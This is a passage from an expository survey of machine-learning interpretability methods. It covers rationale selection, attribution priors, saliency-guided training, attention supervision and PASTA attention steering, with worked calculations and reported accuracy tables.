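penalty = λ₁ · | selected share − s | + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Suppose the selector keeps 14 of 100 words and the target is 10%. The length term is |0.14 − 0.10| = 0.04 before weighting, whichever 14 words it keeps. If those words form two blocks inside the text, the mask changes four times, once at each end of each block. If they are 14 isolated words inside the text, it changes 28 times.

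The continuity penalty can be large compared with the prediction error. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting the 14 words adds 0.0042 to the training loss. The mask changes add another 0.0024 if the words form two blocks (four changes), or 0.0168 if the words are all separated (28 changes). The difference, 0.0144, is larger than the entire average squared error of one of the researchers' networks that read the full reviews, which was 0.0087. The selected words may therefore form readable phrases because of the penalty, and the predictor may not need every word in them.

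Dai and Goebel change the length term to the square of the difference between the selected and the intended number of words, which gives (14 − 10)² = 16 in the example. They note that some earlier models penalise a selection only when it exceeds the target. Their version also discourages selections shorter than the target, even when an input's label depends on a single word.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether a selection of words can work better than the full text. The task was to find similar questions on a forum for users of Ubuntu, a computer operating system, where long descriptions often contain irrelevant details. The score was mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions appear near the top of the results. The full descriptions scored 53.0%. A selector that kept 11.6% of the words removed some of the irrelevant details and scored 54.6%. The titles people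 had written for their questions were more useful for the search than the selector's words, scoring 60.0%.

### Training through a hard choice

A mask of zeros and ones blocks the ordinary gradient, as it does in VMASK. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, the score-function estimator mentioned earlier. It draws a mask, measures its cost and estimates the selector's gradient as

cost · gradient of log p(mask)

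Training then moves the selector's parameters in the opposite direction, so that masks with a high loss become less likely. The method uses only the loss of each drawn mask, so the predictor's output does not have to change smoothly with the mask.

A calculation for one word shows why the estimates are noisy. Suppose the selector keeps the word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.6 without it. A sigmoid function converts the selector's raw score for the word into the keep-probability. The gradient of the log-probability of the draw with respect to this score is 0.5 when the draw keeps the word and −0.5 when it doesn't. Multiplying by the loss gives the two possible estimates, 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.6 · (−0.5) = −0.3. Their average, −0.1, is the correct gradient and makes the selector more likely to keep the word. But half of the draws give 0.1, which makes the selector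 less likely to keep it. With many words in the text, the loss for each draw also depends on all the other choices, which adds more noise.

Subtracting a reference cost, called a baseline, reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.4, the two estimates become (−0.2) · 0.5 and 0.2 · (−0.5), which both equal −0.1. A single baseline rarely suits every input, so a model can learn a baseline for each input.

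Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid REINFORCE with a distribution they call HardKuma. It produces exact zeros and ones but also values in between, which let gradients through. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape of the distribution. The model draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates the mask value h in three steps:

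k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2 · k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step draws a value between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.05 gives t = −0.09, which removes the word. A draw of u = 0.5 gives t = 0.575, which weakens the word, and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08, which leaves it unchanged. Over many draws, about 16% of the mask values are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and 64% lie in between.

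Draws that end at exactly 0 or 1 provide no gradient from the prediction error, because a small change in t does not alter the mask value. The intermediate draws do provide one. The length penalty doesn't depend on individual draws at all, because a formula gives the probability of a zero for each word:

expected length = Σ (1 − P(hₜ = 0))

With a = b = 0.5 for all words, the selector keeps an expected 84 words of a 100-word text. Bastings and colleagues set a target for this expected number, and training adjusts the penalty's weight to reach it. They also tried adjusting the weight automatically with REINFORCE, but training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

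On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma matched the full-text model's validation accuracy when it read about 40% of the words. On the test sentences it reached 45.84%, above the REINFORCE model's 42.22% but below the full-text model's 47.4%. At test time, Bastings and colleagues use the most likely outcome for each word, which can be 0, 1 or a value in between. A word in the rationale may therefore reach the predictor at reduced strength, as in VMASK.

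Bastings and colleagues also used HardKuma in a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They masked the attention weights between pairs of words rather than selecting a separate rationale for each sentence, because the answer depends on how the words in the two sentences relate. With 8.5% of these weights above zero, accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 86.5% for the unmasked model.

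Straight-through estimation is a simpler alternative. It calculates a soft mask value with the Gumbel-softmax approximation, then rounds it to 0 or 1 before applying it to the word. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding. If the soft value is 0.91, for example, the predictor receives the whole word, but the selector's gradient is calculated at 0.91. The predictor therefore trains only on words that are fully kept or fully removed. However, the gradient is biased, as it is with Gumbel-softmax.

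### Choosing features by their information

L2X ("learning to explain"), from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, uses a selector to explain a classifier that someone has already trained. The labels in its training data are the classifier's own outputs. L2X searches for the k features with the greatest mutual information with those outputs:

maximise I(X_S; Y), where S contains k features of the input X

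Like VMASK, L2X instead maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. It trains a second network to predict the classifier's output from the selected features, and the bound rises with the log-probability this network assigns to that output.

During training, L2X makes k soft Gumbel-softmax choices among all the features and keeps each feature's highest value across those choices. Two choices can fall on the same word, so when k is ten, L2X may select fewer than ten different words. Once trained, the selector takes the k features with the highest scores. It explains each input with one pass through a network, while LIME and a common version of SHAP run the classifier thousands of times.

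Chen and colleagues tested L2X on IMDB film reviews averaging 231 words. For over 90% of the reviews, the classifier gave the same label from ten selected words as from the whole text. The classifier for pictures of the handwritten digits 3 and 8 gave the same answer from four of the 49 patches as from the whole picture in 95.8% of cases.

According to *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 framework for comparing explanation methods, the mutual-information interpretation of L2X holds only if the explained classifier gives the true label probabilities and the second network gives the true probabilities for each selection. Real classifiers make mistakes, and when one calls a negative review positive, L2X looks for words that reproduce this answer. Those words are useful for understanding the classifier but may reveal little about the review.

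A fixed k also means selecting the same number of features for easy and difficult inputs. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary by deciding separately whether to keep each feature and penalising the number kept. It trains the selector using a third network as a baseline. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability as statistical inference* that the best weight for this penalty is hard to find in practice.

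INVASE's objective is a KL divergence between the label probabilities given the whole input and those given the selection. The average divergence is

average of log p(Y | X) − average of log p(Y | X_S)

The selection does not affect the first term, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second term. L2X does the same when it maximises mutual information. Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X, INVASE and the original model of Lei and colleagues can all be written as one statistical model. The three methods differ in how they draw masks, limit the selection and replace the missing features.

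The choice of replacement for a missing feature matters most for pictures and tables. A text model can delete a word, but most image models need an input of fixed size, so a missing feature has to be replaced, usually with zero. In pictures of white digits on black, zero means black, so a hidden piece of a stroke looks like empty background. Senetaire and colleagues instead fill the gaps with values drawn from a model of what usually appears alongside the selected features, and average the predictions over several draws. This led to more reasonable selections in their experiments. But the method needs an additional model to generate the replacements, and the predictor then responds to features that were never in the input.

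Paranjape and colleagues (2020) used the information bottleneck to control the length of the rationale. Their method uses the same kind of penalty as VMASK but replaces the reference value of 0.5 with a lower one, often called a sparse prior. With a reference of 0.1 and natural logarithms, always keeping a word gives a divergence of 2.30, while always removing it gives only 0.11. The model therefore removes words by default and keeps a word only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

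### Training the selector and the predictor separately

FRESH, a 2020 method by Jain and colleagues, avoids the hard choice during training. As Dai and Goebel summarise it, an ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts. A simple rule then picks the most important words in each text, for example those with the highest attention scores in a trained BERT model. These picks serve as labels for training a selector, and a separate predictor learns to classify the shortened texts. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this kind of separate training avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE.

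The guarantee holds even if the attention scores describe the first classifier badly, because the final predictor is a different network that sees only the selected words. Poor scores can still lower the predictor's accuracy by leaving out words it needs. The selector and predictor train separately, so the selector cannot learn from the predictor's errors.

### One model that marks its own input

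In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) use a single model that reads the full text and outputs class probabilities and a separate mask for each class. The masks for "positive" and "negative" can therefore highlight different passages in a film review that praises the acting and criticises the plot.

The model learns to classify from the unaltered text, as any classifier would. To train the masks, Brinner and Zarrieß create two altered versions of each text:

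kept text = m · x + (1 − m) · b

complement = (1 − m) · x + m · b

Here x is a word's embedding, m is its mask value between 0 and 1, and b is an uninformative embedding, such as that of the filler token used to lengthen short texts. A word with a mask value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its embedding in the first version and 10% in the second. The same model then classifies both versions. Training rewards masks when the first version leads to the correct label, and penalises them when the second still gives that label a probability above a small threshold. Because the mask values are continuous, training can use ordinary gradients.

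The mask training changes only how the model produces masks and does not teach it to classify the altered texts better. If it did, the classifier might adapt to whatever the masks kept. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that the rationale therefore explains the classification without determining it, and that accuracy should not fall below an ordinary classifier's.

The masks are also designed to cover longer passages. The model gives each word a score w and a spread σ, and a word at distance d receives w · exp(−d²/σ) from it. With σ = 1, the next word receives 37% of the score, and with σ = 10 it receives 90%. A sigmoid function converts the sum of the contributions a word receives into its mask value. Training favours large spreads, so neighbouring words tend to get similar values.

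This method no longer guarantees that masked words are excluded, because the final prediction uses the full text. A word with a mask value near zero may still have influenced it. The model also evaluates the masks using blended texts that its classifier did not learn to handle. Its rationales therefore need the same faithfulness tests as attributions, even though one model produces both the label and the mask.

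### Learning selections from a stronger model

Dai and Goebel tested how much accuracy select-then-predict models lose, and whether a smaller model can learn its selections from a larger one. They call their method REKD, for rationale extraction with knowledge distillation. Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In REKD, the teacher is a select-then-predict model trained on task labels, so the student doesn't need people to show it what to select.

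The student's loss combines its own training with imitation:

loss = 0.3 · own loss + 0.7 · ( 0.5 · KL for the selections + τ² · KL for the labels )

The student's own loss contains the prediction error and the length penalty. The first KL term compares the teacher's and the student's soft mask values for every feature, and the second compares their label probabilities. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1, so the teacher's mask values go from rough preferences to nearly hard choices. The factor τ² keeps the label term from becoming too weak at high temperatures.

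For images, Dai and Goebel used three sizes of vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and combines them by attention. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad classes. The selectors kept 29 of the 196 patches in each picture, or about 15%. For IMDB reviews, they used three sizes of BERT, and the selectors kept about 10% of up to 256 tokens. The table gives average accuracies over ten training runs, in percent.

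| Dataset and model | Whole input | Selected part | Selected part, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT Base | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Base | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |
| IMDB, BERT Base | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
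| IMDB, BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB, BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Reading less hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. BERT Base lost only 0.2 points on film reviews, where a few words are often enough to show the sentiment. ViT Base lost 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100, although it read the same share of each picture in both datasets. Dai and Goebel suggest that 15% of the patches may be too few for the finer distinctions in CIFAR-100.

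Both small BERT models did better reading a tenth of the text with a teacher than reading all of it without one. A stronger model's label probabilities might have helped the full-text models too, so this comparison doesn't show that reading less improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ViT Small with a teacher reached 84.5%, which was above the 83.0% average for ViT Base selectors but below the 84.8% of the ViT Base model that served as its teacher.

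### Why weak models struggle

The selector learns which words matter from the predictor's errors, but the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes to it. Suppose an untrained selector often picks "cinema" and rarely picks "clever". The predictor may learn a weak link between "cinema" and positive reviews but almost nothing about "clever". A mask that keeps "clever" then does not improve the prediction, so the selector gets little training signal to choose it again. Researchers call this interlocking, and Dai and Goebel describe it as a "chicken and egg" problem.

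Learning what to select is also difficult because there are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 29 of 196 patches, and the label does not show which patches were useful. A strong network can predict reasonably well from a poor selection, so the selector soon receives useful feedback. A weaker network gives less reliable feedback, and its selector is also worse at recognising the important parts.

The results with a teacher support this explanation. ViT Tiny lost 17.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it had to select patches on its own, and recovered 13.9 of them with a teacher while reading the same share of each picture. A small predictor can therefore classify most pictures from 15% of the patches if the selections are good. Without a teacher, ViT Tiny had to read 45% of the patches to reach about the same accuracy, 93.5%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher recovered only about half of the lost accuracy,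 so poor selection was probably not the only problem.

Dai and Goebel also tested each part of the teacher's guidance separately on CIFAR-10. ViT Tiny reached 93.0% when it imitated only the teacher's selections, almost as high as with both kinds of guidance. When it imitated only the teacher's label probabilities, it reached 65%, well below the 79.7% it reached alone. A teacher of its own size raised accuracy only to 82%, so most of the benefit came from the larger model's better selections rather than from having a second training signal.

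The student also did slightly worse when it learned only by imitating the teacher, without its own loss. ViT Tiny scored 92.8% instead of 93.6%, and ViT Small 96.7% instead of 96.8%. Dai and Goebel compare this setting to FRESH because the selector and the predictor receive separate training signals. The difference for ViT Small is too small to mean much, but ViT Tiny seems to have benefited from also searching for its own selections.

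## How can training shift a model's reliance without hiding any input?

Some methods change the training objective so that the trained model relies on fewer words or pixels but still receives all of them, unlike select-then-predict models, which hide part of the input. As with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, a feature with a low importance score may therefore still have influenced the prediction.

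### Saliency-guided training

Saliency is another word for attribution, used mainly for gradient-based scores. In an ordinary network, gradients can fluctuate sharply when the input changes slightly, so unimportant features sometimes get high scores. Most remedies change the explanation method, for example by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of the input. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) instead changes how the network learns, so that irrelevant features end up with gradients near zero.

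At each training step, the method ranks the features of an input by gradient and makes a copy in which other values replace the k lowest-ranked features. The model then makes a prediction for both versions, and training reduces

loss = label error on the full input + λ · KL( full prediction ‖ masked prediction )

Ismail and colleagues replace masked pixels in images with random values. In text, they replace each masked word with the last high-ranked word before it. They also tried deleting the masked words or replacing them with placeholders or random words, but repeating the high-ranked word worked best.

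Suppose the text is "Clever and moving piece of cinema", the label is positive, and the gradients of the six words have sizes 0.80, 0.05, 0.60, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.30. If k is half of the words, the method masks "and", "piece" and "of", and the copy reads "Clever clever moving moving moving cinema". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the original and 0.70 for the copy. With natural logarithms and λ = 1, the loss is

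−log 0.9 + 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.3) = 0.105 + 0.116 = 0.22

The update adjusts the model's parameters to reduce both terms. If the model depended less on the three masked words, the copy's probability could rise to 0.88, which would reduce the second term to 0.002. When the same text appears again, the method calculates new gradients and may mask different words.

The paper's formula sorts gradients by value, so taken literally it would first mask words with large negative gradients, even though those words can be important. The stated aim is to remove features with gradients near zero, which requires sorting by absolute value, as in this example.

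### What saliency-guided training changed

Ismail and colleagues masked half of the pixels in images and 60% to 80% of the words in texts. Accuracy, averaged over five training runs, hardly changed. It fell from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 88.9% to 89.8% on film reviews, a gain of about two reviews in a test set of 200.

The effect on explanations varied by dataset. For an LSTM on film reviews, the comprehensiveness of gradient explanations rose from 0.200 to 0.240, and their sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. On FEVER, a task about checking claims against a text, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.007 to 0.008. On both FEVER and e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the words from any of the three explanation methods, with or without guided training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that cutting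 a text down to a few words may itself disturb the model.

They also built ten artificial time-series datasets whose informative features they knew in advance. Guided training helped most explanation methods find these features in a convolutional network, but it mostly didn't help in a transformer, the attention-based design behind BERT and most current language models. For the transformer, average precision fell with five of the six explanation methods and average recall fell with four, although the paper's supplement describes the transformer's recall as improved.

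Guided training also takes longer. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training needed 118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each, or about 47 minutes. Guided training needed 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or about 155 minutes, and used twice the memory.

These experiments compare guided training only with ordinary training, not with training on randomly masked copies, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from ranking the features. A network trained on masked inputs may also do better on the incomplete texts in a sufficiency test. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) later combined guided training with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, to classify medical images.

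### Why a gradient of zero can mislead

A feature can be important even when its gradient is near zero. Suppose a model's output equals a feature x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) calls this saturation and gives it as a reason not to base training on plain gradients.

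Integrated gradients, an older explanation method, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplying this average by the difference between the two inputs. With a reference of x = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 · 0.5 = 1, exactly the change in output. But someone has to choose the reference, and if they choose a black image, for example, black pixels always get an attribution of zero.

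Erion and colleagues use many references drawn from the training data. Their method, expected gradients, calculates

attribution of feature i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · gradient at x′ + α · (x − x′)

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. They found that one random draw per input was enough during training, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient calculation per step, while integrated gradients would need hundreds. More draws quickly become expensive. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a training step on a large image dataset took 1.12 seconds using expected gradients with 32 references, about 130 times as long as with the paper's own attribution method.

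### Penalties on the shape of attributions

Erion and colleagues use the term attribution prior for a training penalty on a model's attributions:

loss = label error + λ · Ω(attributions)

The function Ω encodes a preference about the attributions. The penalty of Ross and colleagues fits this form, but someone must mark individual features to use it. Other priors specify only an overall pattern, such as a few features having most of the importance, and training determines which features those are.

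To encourage this pattern, Erion and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For p features with average absolute attributions a, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2 · p · Σ aᵢ)

If four features have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, G is 0.60. With equal shares of 0.25, G is 0. The training objective rewards a high G.

They tested this prior by predicting ten-year survival from the medical records of 13,000 patients, but trained each network on only 100 patients and used another 100 for tuning. Over 200 repetitions with different random samples, networks trained with the prior predicted more accurately and relied on fewer features than networks trained with standard sparsity penalties on their parameters or gradients. Small training sets favour methods that stop a model from using too many features, so the advantage may be smaller with more data.

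Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, penalises the entropy of SHAP values instead. For each input, the method converts the absolute values into shares that add up to 1 and calculates

entropy = −Σ share · log(share)

SHAP values of 1.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and an entropy of 0.59. Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four features. The penalty is therefore lower for the concentrated attribution, whichever feature has the largest share.

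Entropy is calculated for each input separately, while the Gini prior uses averages over the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has four patients and four columns, and each patient's prediction depends entirely on a different column. Every patient's entropy is 0, the best possible value. The average attributions are equal across the columns, so G is also 0, the worst possible value. The Gini prior would therefore push the model towards using the same few columns for every patient, while the entropy penalty would not.

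Saadallah adds a second penalty, for stability, on differences between inputs' SHAP values. The stated purpose is to give similar inputs similar explanations, but the formula compares all pairs of inputs, including dissimilar ones. An input's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so if every input had the same SHAP values, every input would get the same prediction. A strong stability penalty therefore conflicts with learning the task.

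Saadallah tested both penalties together in LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, on five regression and five classification datasets, but does not explain how the penalties affect the choice of the next tree. On the classification datasets, average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65, equivalent to going from about 6.2 equally important features to 5.2. The F1 score for the labels rose slightly, from 0.914 to 0.921, but the measure of stability fell from 0.865 to 0.860, even though one of the penalties was meant to raise it. Low entropy alone does not make a good model, since a single decision tree had an even lower entropy of 1.25 but also the lowest F1 score, 0.885.

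### Which penalties add outside knowledge?

The sparsity and entropy penalties assume only that a few features are enough, and don't specify which ones or how they relate to each other. Saliency-guided training makes a similar assumption when the researcher chooses k. The labels and the model's own calculations determine everything else.

Another prior from Erion and colleagues assumes that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions. This holds for most images, but not always, since an object's edge can matter more than its surface. On CIFAR-10, the prior lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%, but on test images with strong added noise, accuracy was more than twice the ordinary network's. The researchers had accepted any penalty weight that kept test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When they limited the drop in accuracy to 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

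A third prior uses specific knowledge from biology. The task was to predict how leukaemia cells from different patients would respond to drugs, based on the activity of their genes. The prior used an existing map of gene interactions and penalised differences in importance between connected genes:

penalty = Σ Wᵢⱼ · (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

W is the strength of the connection between two genes. If two genes have importances of 0.6 and 0.2, a connection of strength 1 adds 0.16 to the penalty, and an unconnected pair adds nothing. Nobody marks the important genes, but the map adds information that isn't in the drug data.

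The network with this prior predicted drug response better than an ordinary network. When Erion and colleagues replaced the map with a randomised one, the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the biological information, because smoother attributions alone should have helped with the random map too. Applying the original map to plain gradients did not help significantly, so the choice of attribution method also mattered.

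### Attention targets from correct and incorrect predictions

Some methods train attention weights towards target values that the model helps to produce. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction, but changing them during training does change what the model computes.

In *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019) take their targets from the model's attention and from whether its predictions are correct. The task is to judge the sentiment a text expresses about one aspect of its subject, such as the place or the service in a restaurant review. Tang and colleagues argue that attention concentrates on frequent words with a strong sentiment and neglects rarer ones. For instance, if "small" often appears in negative training sentences, the model may learn little about "crowded". *Enhanced Aspect-Based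 Sentiment Analysis Models with Progressive Self-supervised Attention Learning* (2021), which extends the method, illustrates the same problem with "huge", a word that appears only in positive sentences in its example.

The method finds the most attended word, records it, masks it, and repeats to find others. Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with the sentence "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick", where the sentiment about the place is negative.

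1. Attention is highest on "small", and the prediction is correct, so the method records "small" as helpful.
2. With "small" masked, attention is highest on "crowded". The prediction is still correct, so "crowded" is also helpful.
3. With both words masked, attention is highest on "quick" and the model predicts "positive". The method records "quick" as misleading.
4. With all three masked, attention is too evenly spread to pick out a word, so the search ends.

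The method stops when the entropy of the attention weights reaches 3 bits, the entropy of an even spread over eight words. The two helpful words then get targets of 0.5 each, and "quick" gets 0. The final training adds a penalty to the label error for the distance between these targets and the actual attention weights. The masks are no longer needed, and the finished model reads the whole sentence.

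A simple attention model's accuracy rose from 68.97% to 70.53% on laptop reviews, from 77.32% to 78.75% on restaurant reviews, and from 67.71% to 69.64% on tweets. The method adds several rounds of training, so Tang and colleagues gave the original model the same number of extra rounds. Its accuracy barely changed, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. The word "uncomfortable" appeared in only two training examples. In a second model, its weight in one test sentence rose from 0.006 to 0.294, and the prediction became correct.

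The restaurant example also shows that a correct prediction does not prove that the most attended word was a good reason for it. In the fourth round, the model still correctly predicted "negative", although all three descriptive words were masked. Only the entropy threshold stopped the method from recording another word as helpful.

### Counterfactual checks on attention

*Less is More* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) starts with words that are often important for the task. For sentiment, it uses SentiWordNet, a public list of words with sentiment scores. To decide whether a message is about baseball or hockey, it uses a program that finds names. These resources contain outside knowledge about words, but nobody marks the training texts.

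A word on the list may be irrelevant in a particular text, so the method runs a counterfactual check on each one. It sets the word's attention weight to zero, rescales the other weights and predicts again. If the class probabilities shift by less than 0.3 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes), the method halves the word's score.

The target for word t depends on its score Aₜ:

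target = exp(λ · Aₜ) / Σ exp(λ · Aⱼ)

Suppose "crowded" and "quick" score 1 in the eleven-word restaurant sentence, and the other nine words score 0. With λ = 3, "crowded" and "quick" each get a target of 0.41. Removing attention from "quick" changes the probability of "negative" only from 0.80 to 0.75, a distance of 0.05, so its score falls to 0.5. Removing attention from "crowded" has a large effect, so its score stays at 1. The method then doubles λ to 6, which gives a target of 0.93 for "crowded" and 0.05 for "quick". If both words had failed the check, their targets would have stayed at 0.41, because doubling λ would cancel out halving their scores.

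A cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when two distributions match, then trains the attention weights towards the new targets. The cycle of checking and training repeats up to five times. With the full method, a recurrent network's accuracy rose from 83.96% to 85.72% on SST-2, from 88.07% to 90.10% on IMDB, and from 86.04% to 89.13% on the baseball and hockey messages. BERT without the method still did better on all three datasets, with accuracy of at least 91.67%. Choi and colleagues report that the method helps less on longer texts.

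### Training attention without fixed targets

*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) trains attention directly on measures of explanation quality. Kamp and colleagues report that it adds loss terms for criteria such as sufficiency, so the training signal comes from how well the attended words support the prediction. They also report that it outperformed other ways of guiding attention on models including GPT-2-medium and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. However, a good sufficiency score is weaker evidence of faithfulness after training on sufficiency, because the score may have improved without the explanations becoming more faithful in other respects.

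A more recent method compares learned attention with random attention. For images of faces, Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, calculate

difference = prediction with learned attention − prediction with random attention

An additional loss trains the difference between the model's predictions with learned and random attention to match the correct label. If the correct class scores 3 with learned attention and 2 with random attention, the difference is 1, and training pushes it higher. The model can increase the difference by finding more useful parts of the face, but also by making worse predictions when attention is random. The random weights vary between draws and sometimes fall on informative regions, so the learned attention has to outperform a range of alternatives.

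### The circularity objection

Training a model on its own estimates of importance may entrench its early mistakes. Suppose we applied saliency-guided training to Decoy MNIST, where a grey square reveals the digit in the training pictures. If the network already relies on the square, the square will probably have large gradients and stay in the masked copy. The predictions for the original and the masked copy will then agree, and the penalty will be small even if the copy has lost parts of the digit. The labels won't correct this, because the square predicts them perfectly during training.

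Attention targets have the same problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues observe in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality* that ordinary attention often gives high weight to seemingly unimportant conjunctions. If those weights become targets, training will reinforce them. Wu and colleagues also warn that guiding attention can affect classification performance, especially in specialised fields.

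Saliency-guided training recalculates the feature ranking at every step and still penalizes label errors on the full input, so a feature can regain importance if the network needs it to predict the labels. In a small experiment on MNIST, Ismail and colleagues compared guided training from the start with guided training of a network that had already learned the task. When the top-ranked pixels were deleted, accuracy fell faster for the network guided from the start. This indicates sharper explanations and suggests that rankings from an untrained network do little harm, but the test does not show whether the network chose the right pixels.

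Tang and colleagues use the labels to reject words that lead to errors, and mask the words they have already found to make the model look for others. Choi and colleagues keep a high target for a word only if attention to it affects the prediction.

Choi and colleagues also tested the circularity objection directly. They used an ordinary model's own attention weights, instead of a public resource, as the starting targets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

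| Source of the attention targets | SST-2 | IMDB | Baseball or hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targets | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| Model's own attention | 83.53 | 86.93 | 85.12 |
| Own attention, with counterfactual check | 84.35 | 88.03 | 88.23 |
| Public resource | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Public resource, with counterfactual check | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

Copying the model's own attention lowered accuracy on all three datasets, as expected from the objection. Adding the counterfactual check recovered nearly all of the loss on IMDB and raised accuracy above its original level on the other two. The paper gives only one accuracy per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance, but the gain of 3.11 points on the baseball and hockey messages is larger.

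However, the check corrects only one kind of mistake, by lowering the targets of words that attract attention without affecting the prediction. On Decoy MNIST, removing attention from the grey square would change the prediction, so the check would not lower the square's target. The labels do not help either, because the method of Tang and colleagues would record the square as helpful whenever the prediction was correct. Teaching the model to ignore the square requires outside information, such as pictures in which the square does not match the digit. For text, public resources supply some outside information, which may be why they gave higher accuracy than the model's own attention on SST-2 and IMDB, even without the check.

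## Can a language model find the important context and be steered towards it?

Attention steering adjusts a trained model's attention weights at run time. A large language model may overlook the one sentence in a long prompt that contains the answer, and steering increases the attention weights on that sentence. Either the user marks the sentence, or the model has to find it.

### PASTA: steering towards marked text

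*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, short for "post-hoc attention steering approach". The user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which each calculate their own attention weights. In some of these heads, PASTA multiplies the weights on unmarked tokens by 0.01, then divides all the weights by their new sum so that they add up to one.

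Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the user marks the last two.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (marked) | Token 4 (marked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After scaling | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After dividing by 0.208 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.721 | 0.240 |

The marked tokens' share rises from 20% to 96%, and token 3 still has three times the weight of token 4. Zhang, Singh and colleagues multiply the weights because adding a large constant to the marked tokens would make their weights almost equal. They also warn against setting α to zero, which would hide the rest of the prompt from the steered heads.

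Steering every head can hurt performance. When asked to give a person's occupation in JSON, a data format, LLaMA-7B did worse with all heads steered than with none. PASTA therefore searches for suitable heads, using 1,000 labelled examples from each of four tasks. It steers one head at a time, ranks the heads by the model's performance on each task, and keeps those that rank among the top few hundred on all four. For LLaMA-7B, this left 25, 53 or 86 heads, depending on the cutoff.

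The search needs task labels and examples with the important text already marked. In these tasks, simple rules such as "the final instruction" or "the first sentence of the biography" marked the text. The search is also slow. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calculates that 1,000 examples would require over a million runs of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

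PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's average score on the four tasks to 95.46%, compared with 67.29% for a plain prompt and 73.45% for a prompt with three worked examples. The paper's reported 22% improvement is the gain in percentage points over the prompt with worked examples. When the head search left out the task being tested, the average was 85.89%, which is a better guide to performance on a new task. Putting asterisks around the important text in the plain prompt, without steering, lowered its average to 49.38%.

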